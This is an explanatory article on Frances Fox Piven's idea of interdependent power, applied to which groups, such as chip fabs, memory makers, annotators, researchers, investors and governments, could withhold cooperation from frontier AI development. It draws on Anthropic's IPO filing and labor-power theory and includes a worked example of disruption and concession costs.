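# Interdependent power and who could withhold cooperation from AI development

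## What does AI development depend on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development means building computer systems that write, program, analyze data and do other tasks that used to need a person. A handful of companies, called frontier laboratories, train the most capable general systems; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies depend largely on other people for chips, electricity, skilled labor, money and legal permission, which those people could in principle withhold. The political scientist Frances Fox Piven calls the power that such dependence creates "interdependent power."

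Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it recently had to describe its dependencies to investors. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the risks in the filing include interruptions at chip factories in Taiwan, reliance on a few cloud companies, and access to electricity and water.

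### Training and deployment

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers and the software that runs it. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. This takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models.

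In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training program changes the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An automatic check can often score mathematics or code. For a legal memo or a medical answer, somebody may have to judge which of two attempts is better, and the laboratory either uses those judgments directly or trains another model to imitate them. Data annotation is the general term for this human labeling, rating and correction.

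In the last stage, deployment, the laboratory puts the finished model on servers, where every user request consumes compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 percent went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took most of the rest. A refusal that stopped only training would leave the models already in service working and earning money, while one that stopped the servers would halt both training and service.

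### Chips and memory

Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how their designs become chips. Engineers lay out the circuit with software that comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) usually makes the most advanced chips, using printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Changing a supplier is slow even where another one exists, because the manufacturer has to test and approve each new tool or material in combination with all the others.

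Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the processor leaves fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged roughly 8 weeks before. A stoppage at a fab could therefore take nearly four months to affect deliveries.

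The scarcest step changes over time. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and advanced packaging (by capacity), but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production. The rest of that production went into phones, personal computers and other products, and Epoch AI points out that AI companies could get more of it by outbidding other buyers. They had no comparable reserve of memory or packaging. The packaging shortage has since eased. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, published in the newsletter techsoda (2026), cites a projection by the market tracker TrendForce that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. The note describes memory as the tighter limit, though this is one advisory firm's reading of a fast-moving market.

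AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 fabs, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Cheap inputs can matter as much as expensive ones. A working paper on supply chain concentration (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and is produced almost entirely by China. Even a steep rise in gallium's price would barely change the price of a chip, but if manufacturers lost the supply altogether, they could not make the chips that need it.

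### Data centers and electricity

Finished chips go into servers in data centers, which construction crews and electricians build on sites that local authorities usually have to approve. Anthropic gets much of its computing capacity from other companies. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic also spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Google is less dependent on outside chip designers. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on processors it designed itself.

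Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips already in place are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of comparison. Frontier laboratories were not yet using most of that capacity, though Epoch AI calls its estimates of their use tentative. If the supply of new chips were interrupted, the existing ones would keep running, and a laboratory with enough money could try to rent more of them.

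A data center also needs grid interconnection, the approval and physical connection that let a large user draw power. Data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections that they will use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. New supply arrives slowly because power plants also have to wait for a connection.

### People, money and permission

Researchers and engineers choose the experiments, write the training software and find out why a run has gone wrong. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on earlier work by Haydn Belfield and describes them as scarce and in high demand. It distinguishes them from the people who contribute to the same models through the "invisible" work of annotation and content moderation, often as gig workers and often in poorer countries.

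Investors pay the costs that revenue does not cover. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and hopes to sell roughly $100 billion in shares, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The buyers will have limited control over the company. Its co-founders will hold, through a separate company, a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust will generally elect a majority of the board.

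Anthropic's customers mostly pay according to how much they use Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has committed itself to years of payments for computing capacity. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional, so the eventual bill could be lower.

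Some companies fill several roles in the AI supply chain. Amazon and Google design chips, rent out servers and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. In the first nine months of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists both companies among Anthropic's backers. Both also compete with Anthropic by offering their own models. Anthropic therefore relies on a less diverse group of companies than a separate count of suppliers for each input would suggest.

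AI development depends on permission from governments, which approve buildings, license exports and decide who may use certain systems. The United States licenses exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China only with evidence that the sales will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Governments can also withdraw permission after a model is in use. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that when Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models in the summer of 2026, it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone.

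The table gives the number of suppliers and how long a replacement takes. Figures are for 2025 or 2026 unless otherwise stated. The table gives no number for replacement time where it varies too much from case to case for one figure to be useful.

| Input | Who supplies it, and how many suppliers | How long a replacement takes | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI processors. AMD, Google and Amazon design alternatives. Three firms hold 74% of the market for design software. | Shorter for a laboratory that already uses several kinds of chip; others must first adapt their software. | Akimitsu |
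| Chip fabrication | TSMC has about 90% of advanced production. ASML alone makes the most advanced printing machines. | Years for a new plant. Chips from an existing plant ship about 16 weeks after fabrication. | Epoch AI; Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold essentially the whole market, the largest of them about 57%. | Slow, since a buyer must test and approve a new supplier's memory and the alternatives are few. | Akimitsu |
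| Advanced packaging | TSMC has about 90%. | TSMC nearly doubled its own monthly capacity during 2025. | Akimitsu; Epoch AI |
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. | Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. | Epoch AI; Tom's Hardware |
| Grid power | Usually one local utility or grid operator for each site. | In the US, about five years for a new power plant to get a connection (2024 figure), and four to eight years for a new transmission line. | Akimitsu |
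| Researchers and engineers | Individual employees, in short supply. | Varies with the specialty and with how much the person alone knows about a project. | Reis |
| Human feedback | Individual annotators, often gig workers. | Varies with the task: general rating needs less preparation than expert review. | Reis |
| Investors | Technology companies and funds, and soon public shareholders. | Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, which it can spend while it looks for others. | Mint |
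| Paying customers | More than 11,900 customers brought Anthropic at least $100,000 each in a year. The five largest brought about 25% of revenue. | No fixed time. A year earlier the company had just over 950 customers of that size. | The Indian Express; ITPro |
| Government permission | One national government for each territory, plus local authorities. Exported chips may also need a license from the exporting country. | No substitute inside the same territory. A company can appeal, comply or move the activity. | Epoch AI |

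### What a refusal might aim at

People who withhold cooperation from AI development may want to stop it, slow it, redirect it, or get a larger share of what it earns. These aims require different amounts of leverage, so an action that is enough for one may be useless for another.

Stopping development is the most demanding goal, because the refusal has to reach every laboratory that could carry on, in every country, and it has to last. A walkout at one company is not enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) illustrates how much states might have to do to maintain a halt. To prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, it proposes that governments monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, the later assembly steps, and key inputs such as ASML's machines. It identifies new chip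 factories as a particular concern, because a country could join the agreement, build up its own chip industry, and then withdraw and produce chips for many years.

Slowing development takes less, since delaying one scarce input can be enough for as long as the delay lasts. But slowing one laboratory is very different from slowing the whole field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position as accepting outside evaluators but refusing to slow down alone, because it wants any wider restraint to apply across the industry. A refusal that holds back only one company may mostly change which company reaches a given capability first.

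Redirecting AI development means letting it continue but ruling out certain uses or clients. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Defense Department AI program. Google could give up that work and keep the rest of its business, so it had far less to lose by agreeing than if employees had demanded that it stop building AI. A company that relied mainly on defense contracts would lose more. Even when employees get their employer to leave a project, the project can continue if the client finds another contractor.

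A larger share of the proceeds might mean higher pay for workers, lower electricity bills for a data center's neighbors, or taxes for a town. To win such a concession, a refusal only has to cost the company more than the concession would, and the company can pay for it out of continued operations. How much the company could share is not obvious from its revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the cost of serving customers by almost $14 billion, but after research and other expenses it had an operating loss of $693 million. A modest raise is probably easier to win than a change in what the company builds, but a large part of the revenue could be harder to win than the company's withdrawal from a single contract.

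People with different aims can join the same refusal and then disagree about when to end it. Those who want a share of the proceeds have a reason to settle and to want the business to grow afterwards. A settlement that sends everyone back to work on better terms is a defeat for those who want development to stop.

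## What is interdependent power, and why does it usually go unused?

Most theories of power would give an annotator or a data center's neighbor little chance of achieving any of these aims, because neither has the money, office or armed force that usually settles a dispute. Frances Fox Piven sought to explain why such people sometimes win anyway. *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, her 2007 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, sets out her explanation (American Sociological Review, 2008).

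Piven uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, the ability to sway what other people do even when they resist. Theorists who accept that definition have mostly listed what gives people this ability, such as wealth, weapons, expertise and prestige. A small group at the top of society holds most of these things and can trade one for another, for instance by spending money to gain political influence. On this view the people at the top should win, and Piven agrees that they usually do.

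There are exceptions, though. Rioting crowds in late medieval cities forced authorities to create early systems of poor relief. Striking workers won labor protections as Europe and the United States industrialized. In Argentina, unemployed workers blocked roads until the government introduced what Piven calls the first unemployment subsidies in Latin American history. The Argentine case is especially puzzling because unemployed people have no work to withhold.

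### Power from cooperation

Piven argues that social life depends on cooperation, so anyone who contributes has potential power over the people who rely on them. Factory owners have power over workers because they control the jobs, but workers also have power over owners because the assembly line can't run without them. Landlords own fields that lie idle unless tenants farm them. Even the unemployed contribute, since everyone else relies on them to follow ordinary civic rules, such as not blocking roads. People use this interdependent power by withdrawing their cooperation or threatening to.

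Two familiar ideas are special cases of this argument. In democratic theory, people have power over officials because officials need their votes, and in Marxist theory, workers have power over capitalists because they can shut down production. Piven thinks this kind of power exists in many other places, including families and churches. In *The Power of Disruption*, an interview by the political scientist Lorraine Minnite (2015), she gave the example of nannies and maids in cities such as New York and London. If they stay home, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may have to stay home too.

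During the American Revolution, people with little property won a specific concession. Piven's *Challenging Authority* (2006) describes how colonial leaders needed ordinary men to fight the British, and how the men realized this. In 1776, militiamen in Philadelphia demanded the right to elect their officers and to vote for the delegates who would write Pennsylvania's constitution. Pennsylvania then stopped basing the right to vote on property ownership.

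Withdrawing cooperation is different from protesting loudly. At the Boston Tea Party, the crowd at the wharf watched in silence as protesters threw the tea into the harbor. A New York rent strike studied by the political scientist Michael Lipsky had courtroom antics and good press coverage, but very few tenants withheld their rent, and the campaign produced little significant reform. Authorities often tolerate loud protest but stop people from withholding cooperation. American courts, for example, have allowed picketing to inform the public but limited the number of picketers so that they cannot physically keep replacement workers out.

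Piven also argues that this kind of power grows as work becomes more specialized. When making a product involves many people in many countries, more people can interrupt production. A company that moves production abroad needs fewer workers at home, but it comes to depend on new workers, shippers and communications networks. If it also keeps little stock in reserve, any interruption affects it sooner. Piven's address mentions copper miners in Peru who went on strike in May 2007, when the price of copper in New York rose to its highest level in 11 months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Bloomberg headline she cites attributes the rise to US economic data as well as the strike, and she does not report whether the miners won anything.

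Longer supply chains do not increase everyone's power equally. A mine's workers have more power over a manufacturer that buys only from that mine than over one that buys from ten and can wait out a strike. Specialization adds to people's power mainly where it makes them hard to replace, as it does for the three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

### Why people rarely use it

If this power is so widespread, people at the bottom of society should win far more often than they do. Piven argues that it usually remains latent leverage, meaning the dependence exists but nobody is using it. She describes five obstacles to using this power.

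The first is that rules often forbid refusal. England's Statute of Laborers of 1349 tied workers to their employers, later laws banned unions, and today some union contracts and public-sector laws prohibit strikes. In *Rulemaking, Rulebreaking, and Power* (2005), Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward, her husband and longtime co-author, describe rule making as a strategy of domination and rule breaking as a way to challenge it. Some rules are compromises that permit refusal within limits, such as laws that set conditions for a legal strike. People who break one rule often appeal to an older one. In the food riots of eighteenth-century Europe, crowds seized bread and sold it at the "just price" that local custom had once guaranteed.

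People also have to recognize that others depend on them, which is difficult when everyone around them values someone else's contribution more. Families have tended to value a husband's wages over a wife's housework, and businesses the owner's capital over the workers' labor. Industrial workers in Europe and North America began to organize only after they had developed a culture of their own, with songs about who had plowed the prairies and dug the mines. Piven notes that people also sometimes overestimate their leverage because they believe that God or fate is on their side.

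Coordination is another obstacle. One person's refusal rarely stops anything, so many people have to act together, whereas an owner can often withdraw capital without organizing anybody. Mines and factories used to make coordination easier by bringing together workers who had the same grievances. Piven doubts that it always requires an organization, since a riot needs little more than a crowd and some means of communication, though a riot may be over in a night while a strike can last for months.

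The people who refuse must also be able to endure the interruption, because they usually depend on the relationship too. Strikers still have to buy food and pay rent, and they may face reprisals. Their employer may also threaten to relocate or hire replacements, which *Challenging Authority* counts as a separate obstacle. Outside help can decide who holds out longer. In 1936, the lieutenant governor of Pennsylvania told steelworkers in Homestead that they could count on government relief money if they went on strike. Piven argues that communities near oil fields and mines often have little to lose from a halt because they receive so little of the proceeds.

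Finally, people have ties to families, churches and political parties, which may discourage them from withholding cooperation. Methodist preachers in early nineteenth-century England warned their parishioners that Luddites, the workers who attacked factories, would suffer forever in hell. The same ties can also encourage resistance. Churches supported the Solidarity movement in Poland and the civil rights movement in the United States, and Piven suggests that a church may sometimes support a movement simply to keep discontented members loyal.

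A group that has overcome these obstacles once tends to repeat the method that worked, even after conditions have changed. People remember the victory, and the organizations and leaders that came out of it keep recommending the same approach. Industrial unions, for example, built their strength in factories, and then companies moved production abroad. Some unions sought alliances with unions in other countries, but Piven describes much of this effort as proclamations and wishful thinking. Employers and governments usually adapt sooner because they have more information and more experts, and they are less afraid of existing rules, which they can often evade or change.

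### From disruption to interdependence

Piven and Cloward had made a narrower argument thirty years earlier, in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). According to Truthout's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?*, they studied four American movements: unemployed workers early in the Great Depression, industrial strikers later in the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare rights campaign of the 1960s and 1970s. They concluded that poor people gained little from elections and lobbying, and that their main tool was disruption, meaning the breakdowns that occur when people defy an institution's rules. They also argued that building formal organizations tended to weaken protest, a claim that is still disputed.

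The later theory is an attempt to explain why disruption works. Piven told Minnite that in the 1960s she first concluded that poor people were disruptive because applications and petitions had failed. She and Cloward came to ask over time what part poor people play in the division of labor. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Get Real* quotes a 1965 draft in which the two wrote that the unorganized poor "have nothing to bargain with." They were writing about ordinary negotiation, and by 1966 they were proposing that poor people sign up for welfare in such numbers that cities would face a fiscal crisis. Still, the emphasis did change, and Piven now says that society includes poor people on bad terms and needs what they do, so it is not quite right to call them excluded.

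The new term also covers more people than the 1977 book did. It applies to well-paid engineers as well as welfare recipients, and to investors who pull their money out of a country. People can also use this power with bad aims or methods. Piven warns that it has always had "a dark side," and her examples include suicide bombers and the Western Federation of Miners, a union that responded violently to violence from companies and the state. In the Niger Delta, militants protesting against the damage done by oil companies took oil workers hostage and blew up facilities. Oil production fell sharply, which is evidence of the militants' power but does not justify what they did.

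### Does the theory explain who wins?

If everyone has interdependent power, the theory may be able to explain any outcome after the fact. It can attribute a successful refusal to people using the power they had, and a failed one to one of the obstacles. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of the 1977 book, similarly argues that "disruption" loses its meaning when Piven and Cloward apply it to voting.

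Piven replies to part of this in *Challenging Authority*. She writes that if power from below were readily available, complex societies would drift toward equality, and they do not. Dependence exists between particular groups in particular places, and the relationships that produce material goods or keep governments in office matter much more than most others. Disrupting these should bring larger concessions and harsher repression than a dispute between beauticians and their clients. This prediction is loose because she gives no way to measure dependence before a dispute begins, which more formal theories attempt to do.

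Piven's best evidence is about timing. She argues that almost all the important US labor, civil rights and welfare legislation of the industrial era passed in two six-year periods, 1933 to 1938 and 1963 to 1968, both times of mass disruption. For example, the number of strikes involving 10,000 or more workers rose from 17 in 1933 to 26 in 1937. Piven acknowledges that correlation does not establish cause. The Depression might have produced both the strikes and the reforms, by putting millions of people out of work and making the old policies look like failures. Other researchers had done little to settle the question by 1998, when *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviewed the literature on what social movements achieve and found little systematic research.

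### Replacement and exit

A target may be able to escape its dependence by leaving or by replacing the people who refuse. When English textile manufacturers switched to machine weaving in the nineteenth century, they hired women and children for the new mills and no longer needed the hand-loom weavers. Employers still depended on workers in general, but that gave the weavers little power.

Piven herself gives another example in a footnote to her address. In Sudan in the 1990s, Western oil companies faced harassment from local rebels and pressure from human rights groups, and most of them left. Companies from China, Malaysia and India then moved in. Piven says the new companies will probably face the same protests, and notes that rebels in Ethiopia stormed a Chinese-run oil field in 2007.

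This is a reasonable answer for people who live near the oil. Nobody can move an oil field, so each new company will depend on the same roads and neighbors as the last. The answer is less convincing for the human rights groups. They had enough leverage over Western companies to help drive them out, but not over Sudanese oil production itself, and the Asian companies may have cared less about their criticism.

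### Divided elites and backlash

The political situation may matter more than the amount of disruption. During the American railroad strikes of 1877, crowds destroyed thousands of railroad cars in riots that spread from Pittsburgh to Chicago, but won no significant reform. In 1894, workers at the Pullman sleeping car company walked out after a series of wage cuts. The American Railway Union then boycotted every train that carried a Pullman car, which paralyzed the major western lines. The railroad owners complained of interference with the mail, and the federal government obtained an injunction and sent troops, which broke the strike and destroyed the union.

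In a sympathetic review for the journal Logos, *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, the sociologist Fred Block concludes that protesters can expect overwhelming repression when political leaders and conservative elites are closely aligned. They do better, he argues, when the party in power cannot risk repressing part of its own base. Allies also seem to help. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, analyzed 53 American protest groups and found that those with many strong alliances tended to be more successful, while those that threatened to replace or destroy established groups usually failed. Groups with good prospects may find it easier to attract allies, which could explain part of the link between alliances and success.

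Piven accepts that politics matters this much, and treats elections as one more relationship of dependence. A party needs a majority, so it avoids issues that would divide its voters. When a movement forces such an issue into the open, politicians offer concessions to hold their coalition together. Movements can also help create the divisions they need. Abolitionists split the major Protestant denominations, which prepared the way for the breakup of the national parties before the Civil War.

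Her reply makes the theory more plausible but less encouraging to anyone planning a refusal. The railroad workers could stop the trains, but they could not get voters to punish a president for sending troops. Block points out that the book does not explain how a movement could ensure that elites are divided when it acts.

Even a successful refusal can bring terrible harm to the people who refuse. When farmers south of Calcutta refused to sell their land for a chemical plant, the Indian authorities shelved the plan, but fourteen farmers were shot dead in the conflict. Opponents may also recover and take back what they conceded. After the Civil War, Black Americans in the South gained political rights, then lost almost all of them under segregation. Unions made large gains in the 1930s, but by the 2000s, according to Block, the share of American workers who belonged to one had fallen to its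 level before those gains.

Piven thinks such reversals support her case, because concessions that wear away once protest stops were probably a response to the protest. But protest could also have provoked the reversals, as when southern whites organized "massive resistance" to the civil rights movement. The reversals were also incomplete, which is more telling. Nobody restored chattel slavery, and the civil rights movement after World War II could still use the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War.

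## How can an actor's leverage be estimated?

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson split dependence into two parts that an observer can look for separately. His theory goes some way toward comparing the leverage of annotators and chip workers, while Piven's later theory alone is little help with this.

Emerson objects to the bare claim that somebody "has power." A person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so the claim means little until we know whom the power is over. He treats power as a feature of a relationship and writes it as an equation:

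Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as B's alternatives improve. An alternative that is hard to reach counts for less. Most relationships run both ways, so a second equation gives B's power over A. A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A.

For example, chip designers depend heavily on the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, and those companies depend on the few designers that buy most of it. Emerson points out that when two sides have equal power, each can still do the other great harm. An annotation company also needs its annotators, but if it can recruit others within a week, it depends very little on any one of them, while an annotator may depend on the company for next month's rent.

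Emerson gives no formula for combining the two parts of dependence and leaves that question to observation, but his equations can still predict which way power will shift. He imagines two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child moves in and befriends just one of them, who now needs the other less and gradually starts getting his way. The other child has lost power even though he hasn't changed. Workers at a memory plant could lose leverage in the same way if a competitor opened a plant in another country.

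The weaker side can respond by wanting less of what the other side provides, finding alternatives, making the other side want more of what the weaker side provides, or cutting off the other side's alternatives. Emerson's example of the last is organized labor, in which workers who might have replaced one another act together. The target of a refusal can use the same methods, for instance by approving a second supplier. Emerson also describes groups giving money and prestige to members who could easily leave, so that those members come to depend on the group. An AI company that pays researchers in shares they receive over several years may be doing something similar.

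An actor's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace, not just on how important its work is. Emerson asks whether people value physicists above plumbers because physics is more important or because physicists are harder to replace, and he suspects the second reason has more influence. A building soon becomes uninhabitable without plumbing, but one plumber has little leverage over a landlord who can call nine others.

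### Skill, position and organization

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes workers' structural power, which comes from their place in the economy, from their associational power, which comes from acting together through unions, parties and other organizations. *Forces of Labor* (2003), by the sociologist Beverly Silver, gives names to two forms of structural power that Wright had described.

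Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills or a tight labor market. Silver also counts the ability to live without a wage, which a researcher who has already sold valuable company shares might have. Workers have workplace bargaining power when stopping their own work would halt much other work. For example, a strike by railway workers can shut down a manufacturer that keeps no stock of parts.

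The same change can reduce the leverage workers get from scarce skills and increase the leverage they get from their position in production. The assembly line made many craft skills unnecessary, so employers could hire people with little or no industrial experience. But it also allowed a small group at one point on the line to stop a whole factory. During the 1936–37 sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, workers occupied a plant that made Chevrolet engines. According to *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023), the occupation tipped the balance toward the strikers.

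The historian John Womack, whose ideas Moody reviews, argues that organizers should look for such positions and worry less about skill. His example is janitors in an office tower. Outsiders may consider their work unskilled, but the offices quickly become unusable without it. This is a good argument for studying how work fits together, but it ignores whether the workers can be replaced. The janitors' position gives them leverage only if the building's owner can't bring in another cleaning company.

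Position may also be useless without organization. In *No Magic Bullet*, Fox-Hodess (2023) writes that she began her research on dockworkers with a view close to Womack's but changed her mind. Ports are vital to trade everywhere, yet dockworkers' unions are weak in countries where unions are generally weak. Colombian dockworkers had a powerful national union until the government privatized the ports in the early 1990s. The union collapsed, and three decades later the workers were still struggling for basic recognition. Ships still needed unloading, so a measure based only on the dockworkers' position would not have shown their loss of power.

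### Measuring position from trade between industries

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to quantify workers' positional power in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), which Wright edited for publication after Perrone died in 1980. Another article on strikes and wages appeared in 1984, with Wright and the sociologist Larry Griffin as co-authors.

Perrone used Italy's input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry. The row for electricity, for instance, shows which industries buy it and how much. A researcher can use these figures to estimate how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. Perrone called the leverage workers get from this ability to disrupt "positional power." Electricity workers should have far more of it than workers who make toys for households.

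The results surprised him. Moody reports that positional power had some effect on wages but little on how readily workers went on strike. One possible explanation is that employers paid more because they feared a strike, so the workers rarely needed to hold one. Workers being unaware of their power could also explain the lack of strikes, but not the higher wages. If the first explanation is right, the number of strikes is a poor measure of leverage, because the most powerful groups may seldom strike.

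Wallace, Rubin and Griffin (1989), in *The Positional Power of American Labor*, applied the idea to the United States for the years 1963 to 1977. Both studies compared whole industries, which hides differences between jobs. A crane operator can hold up a port more easily than a clerk there can. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper on a conference program for August 2026, analyzes occupations instead, combining US input-output tables with data on the jobs in each industry. It measures how much other work lies downstream of an occupation, how central the occupation is to the network, and whether it links otherwise poorly connected parts of the economy.

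Trade tables usually record what buyers spend on a supply, which can be very different from what they would lose if it stopped. Gallium, for example, would barely show up in them, although some chips need it. The tables also leave out stockpiles and the time it takes to switch suppliers, so they are more useful for finding possible bottlenecks than for predicting who would win a dispute.

### The cost of a refusal and the cost of giving in

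Even a very damaging refusal can fail if granting the demand would hurt the target more. In *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010), a study of responses to the American movement, the political scientist Joseph Luders therefore distinguishes two costs. Disruption cost is what a target loses if the refusal continues, and concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand.

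Luders expects a target to give in when its disruption cost is high and its concession cost is low, and to resist when the reverse is true. A target tends to waver if both costs are high and to follow others if both are low. A downtown store that was losing customers to sit-ins and boycotts had a much stronger reason to desegregate its lunch counter than a business that protesters could hardly affect. Emerson's theory contains part of this idea, because he defines power as the amount of resistance one side can overcome and equates that resistance with the cost of meeting the demand.

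A simple formula gives a rough disruption cost:

Loss = daily loss × days beyond the stockpile × share that cannot be replaced

The table below is an illustration. The units are invented and the figures do not describe real companies.

| | Chip plant | Annotation project |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss if all work stops | 100 | 5 |
| Length of stoppage | 18 days | 18 days |
| Stockpile | 10 days | None |
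| Share that cannot be replaced | 60% | 10% |
| Disruption cost | 100 × 8 × 0.6 = 480 | 5 × 18 × 0.1 = 9 |
| Concession cost | 300 | 50 |
| Cheaper choice for the owner | Settle | Wait |

The chip plant's owner saves 180 by settling, while the annotation company would pay 50 to avoid losing 9. The annotators have little leverage partly because their daily effect is small and partly because the company can replace most of their work. If the same project needed medical specialists and the company could replace only a tenth of their work, it would lose 5 × 18 × 0.9, or 81, so it should pay the 50 to settle.

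The timing of losses matters as much as their size. The chip plant loses nothing for the first 10 days and then 60 a day, so its losses reach 300 only at the end of day 15. An owner who expects the strikers to run out of savings on day 14 expects to lose 240 and should wait. The strikers' position also weakens as an announced end date approaches. After 16 of the 18 days, settling would save the owner only 120, so the strikers need a believable threat to extend the strike or hold another one.

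Precedent can make holding out cheaper than settling. Suppose the owner has two more plants of the same kind and would have to give their workers the same deal. Settling would then cost 900 in total, more than the 480 the owner would lose from a strike at the first plant, so the owner should hold out. But if workers at all three plants went on strike together, the owner would lose 1,440, and settling would be cheaper. Workers at different sites therefore have a reason to coordinate when their employer fears setting a precedent.

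A government can also change the result. If a court ordered the chip workers back after 12 days, the owner would lose only 100 × 2 × 0.6, or 120, and would have no reason to pay 300. Fox-Hodess argues that the more strategic an industry is, the more likely the state is to intervene, because a stoppage hurts many other businesses and can turn the public against the strikers. Moody notes that President George W. Bush used the Taft-Hartley Act, a federal labor law, against West Coast dockworkers in 2002, and that the Biden administration later intervened to prevent a national railroad strike.

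Allies can make it harder for the government to intervene in this way. In a dispute over non-union competition, Portuguese dockworkers combined targeted strikes with a coalition that included unemployed people, and Spanish dockworkers threatened to boycott ships from Lisbon. The Portuguese dockworkers won that phase of the dispute. A government may also prefer to help pay for a settlement. If it covered 200 of the 300 that settling would cost the chip owner, the owner would pay only 100, which is less than the 120 it would lose even in the shortened strike.

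The formula leaves out several factors. Some sales are only delayed, while some customers leave for good. The daily loss may also grow as a stoppage goes on. And the owner counts only its own losses. A stoppage at a memory plant could cost AI companies much more than it costs the memory maker, but their losses would influence the outcome only if they pressed for a settlement or helped to pay for one.

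Real figures are scarce and often come from one side of the dispute. During strikes at an Amazon warehouse in Coventry, England, the GMB union estimated that eight days of action cost the company £2 million. The union had a reason to choose a high number, and even an accurate one would have to be compared with the cost of meeting the union's demands.

Concession costs can be harder to estimate than disruption costs. An employer can calculate the cost of a pay raise, but recognizing a union might lead to many later demands or to a calmer workplace. Wright argues that growing worker organization at first harms employers' interests but can begin to help them past some threshold, for instance by improving training and making workers more willing to accept new technology. His model is theoretical, and employers in it still do best when workers are thoroughly disorganized. An employer facing its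 first union therefore has reason to resist, even if a much stronger labor movement might eventually benefit it.

Giving in to a demand to stop developing AI would cost a frontier laboratory close to the value of its whole business. A few weeks' interruption is unlikely to cost that much.

### Six tests

There are no reliable figures on these costs for most of the groups that AI development depends on, but six tests can support a rough comparison. The first three concern what the target would lose. The other three concern whether the group could carry out and sustain a refusal, which is where most of Piven's five obstacles arise.

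| Test | What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Can the target get the same contribution from other people, places, suppliers or machines, and how soon? | Replacement reduces the loss. A laboratory might, for example, use more compute to make up for missing researchers. |
| Time until the refusal is felt | How long do stockpiles, finished products or work already under way last? | A refusal that ends before then costs the target little. |
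| Concentration | How few people, companies or sites provide the contribution? | When there are few, a small group can cause a large interruption, but a government can also find and pressure it more easily. |
| Ability to act together | Do the people know one another, agree on a demand and have a way to decide? | Scattered refusals are easier to replace or ignore. |
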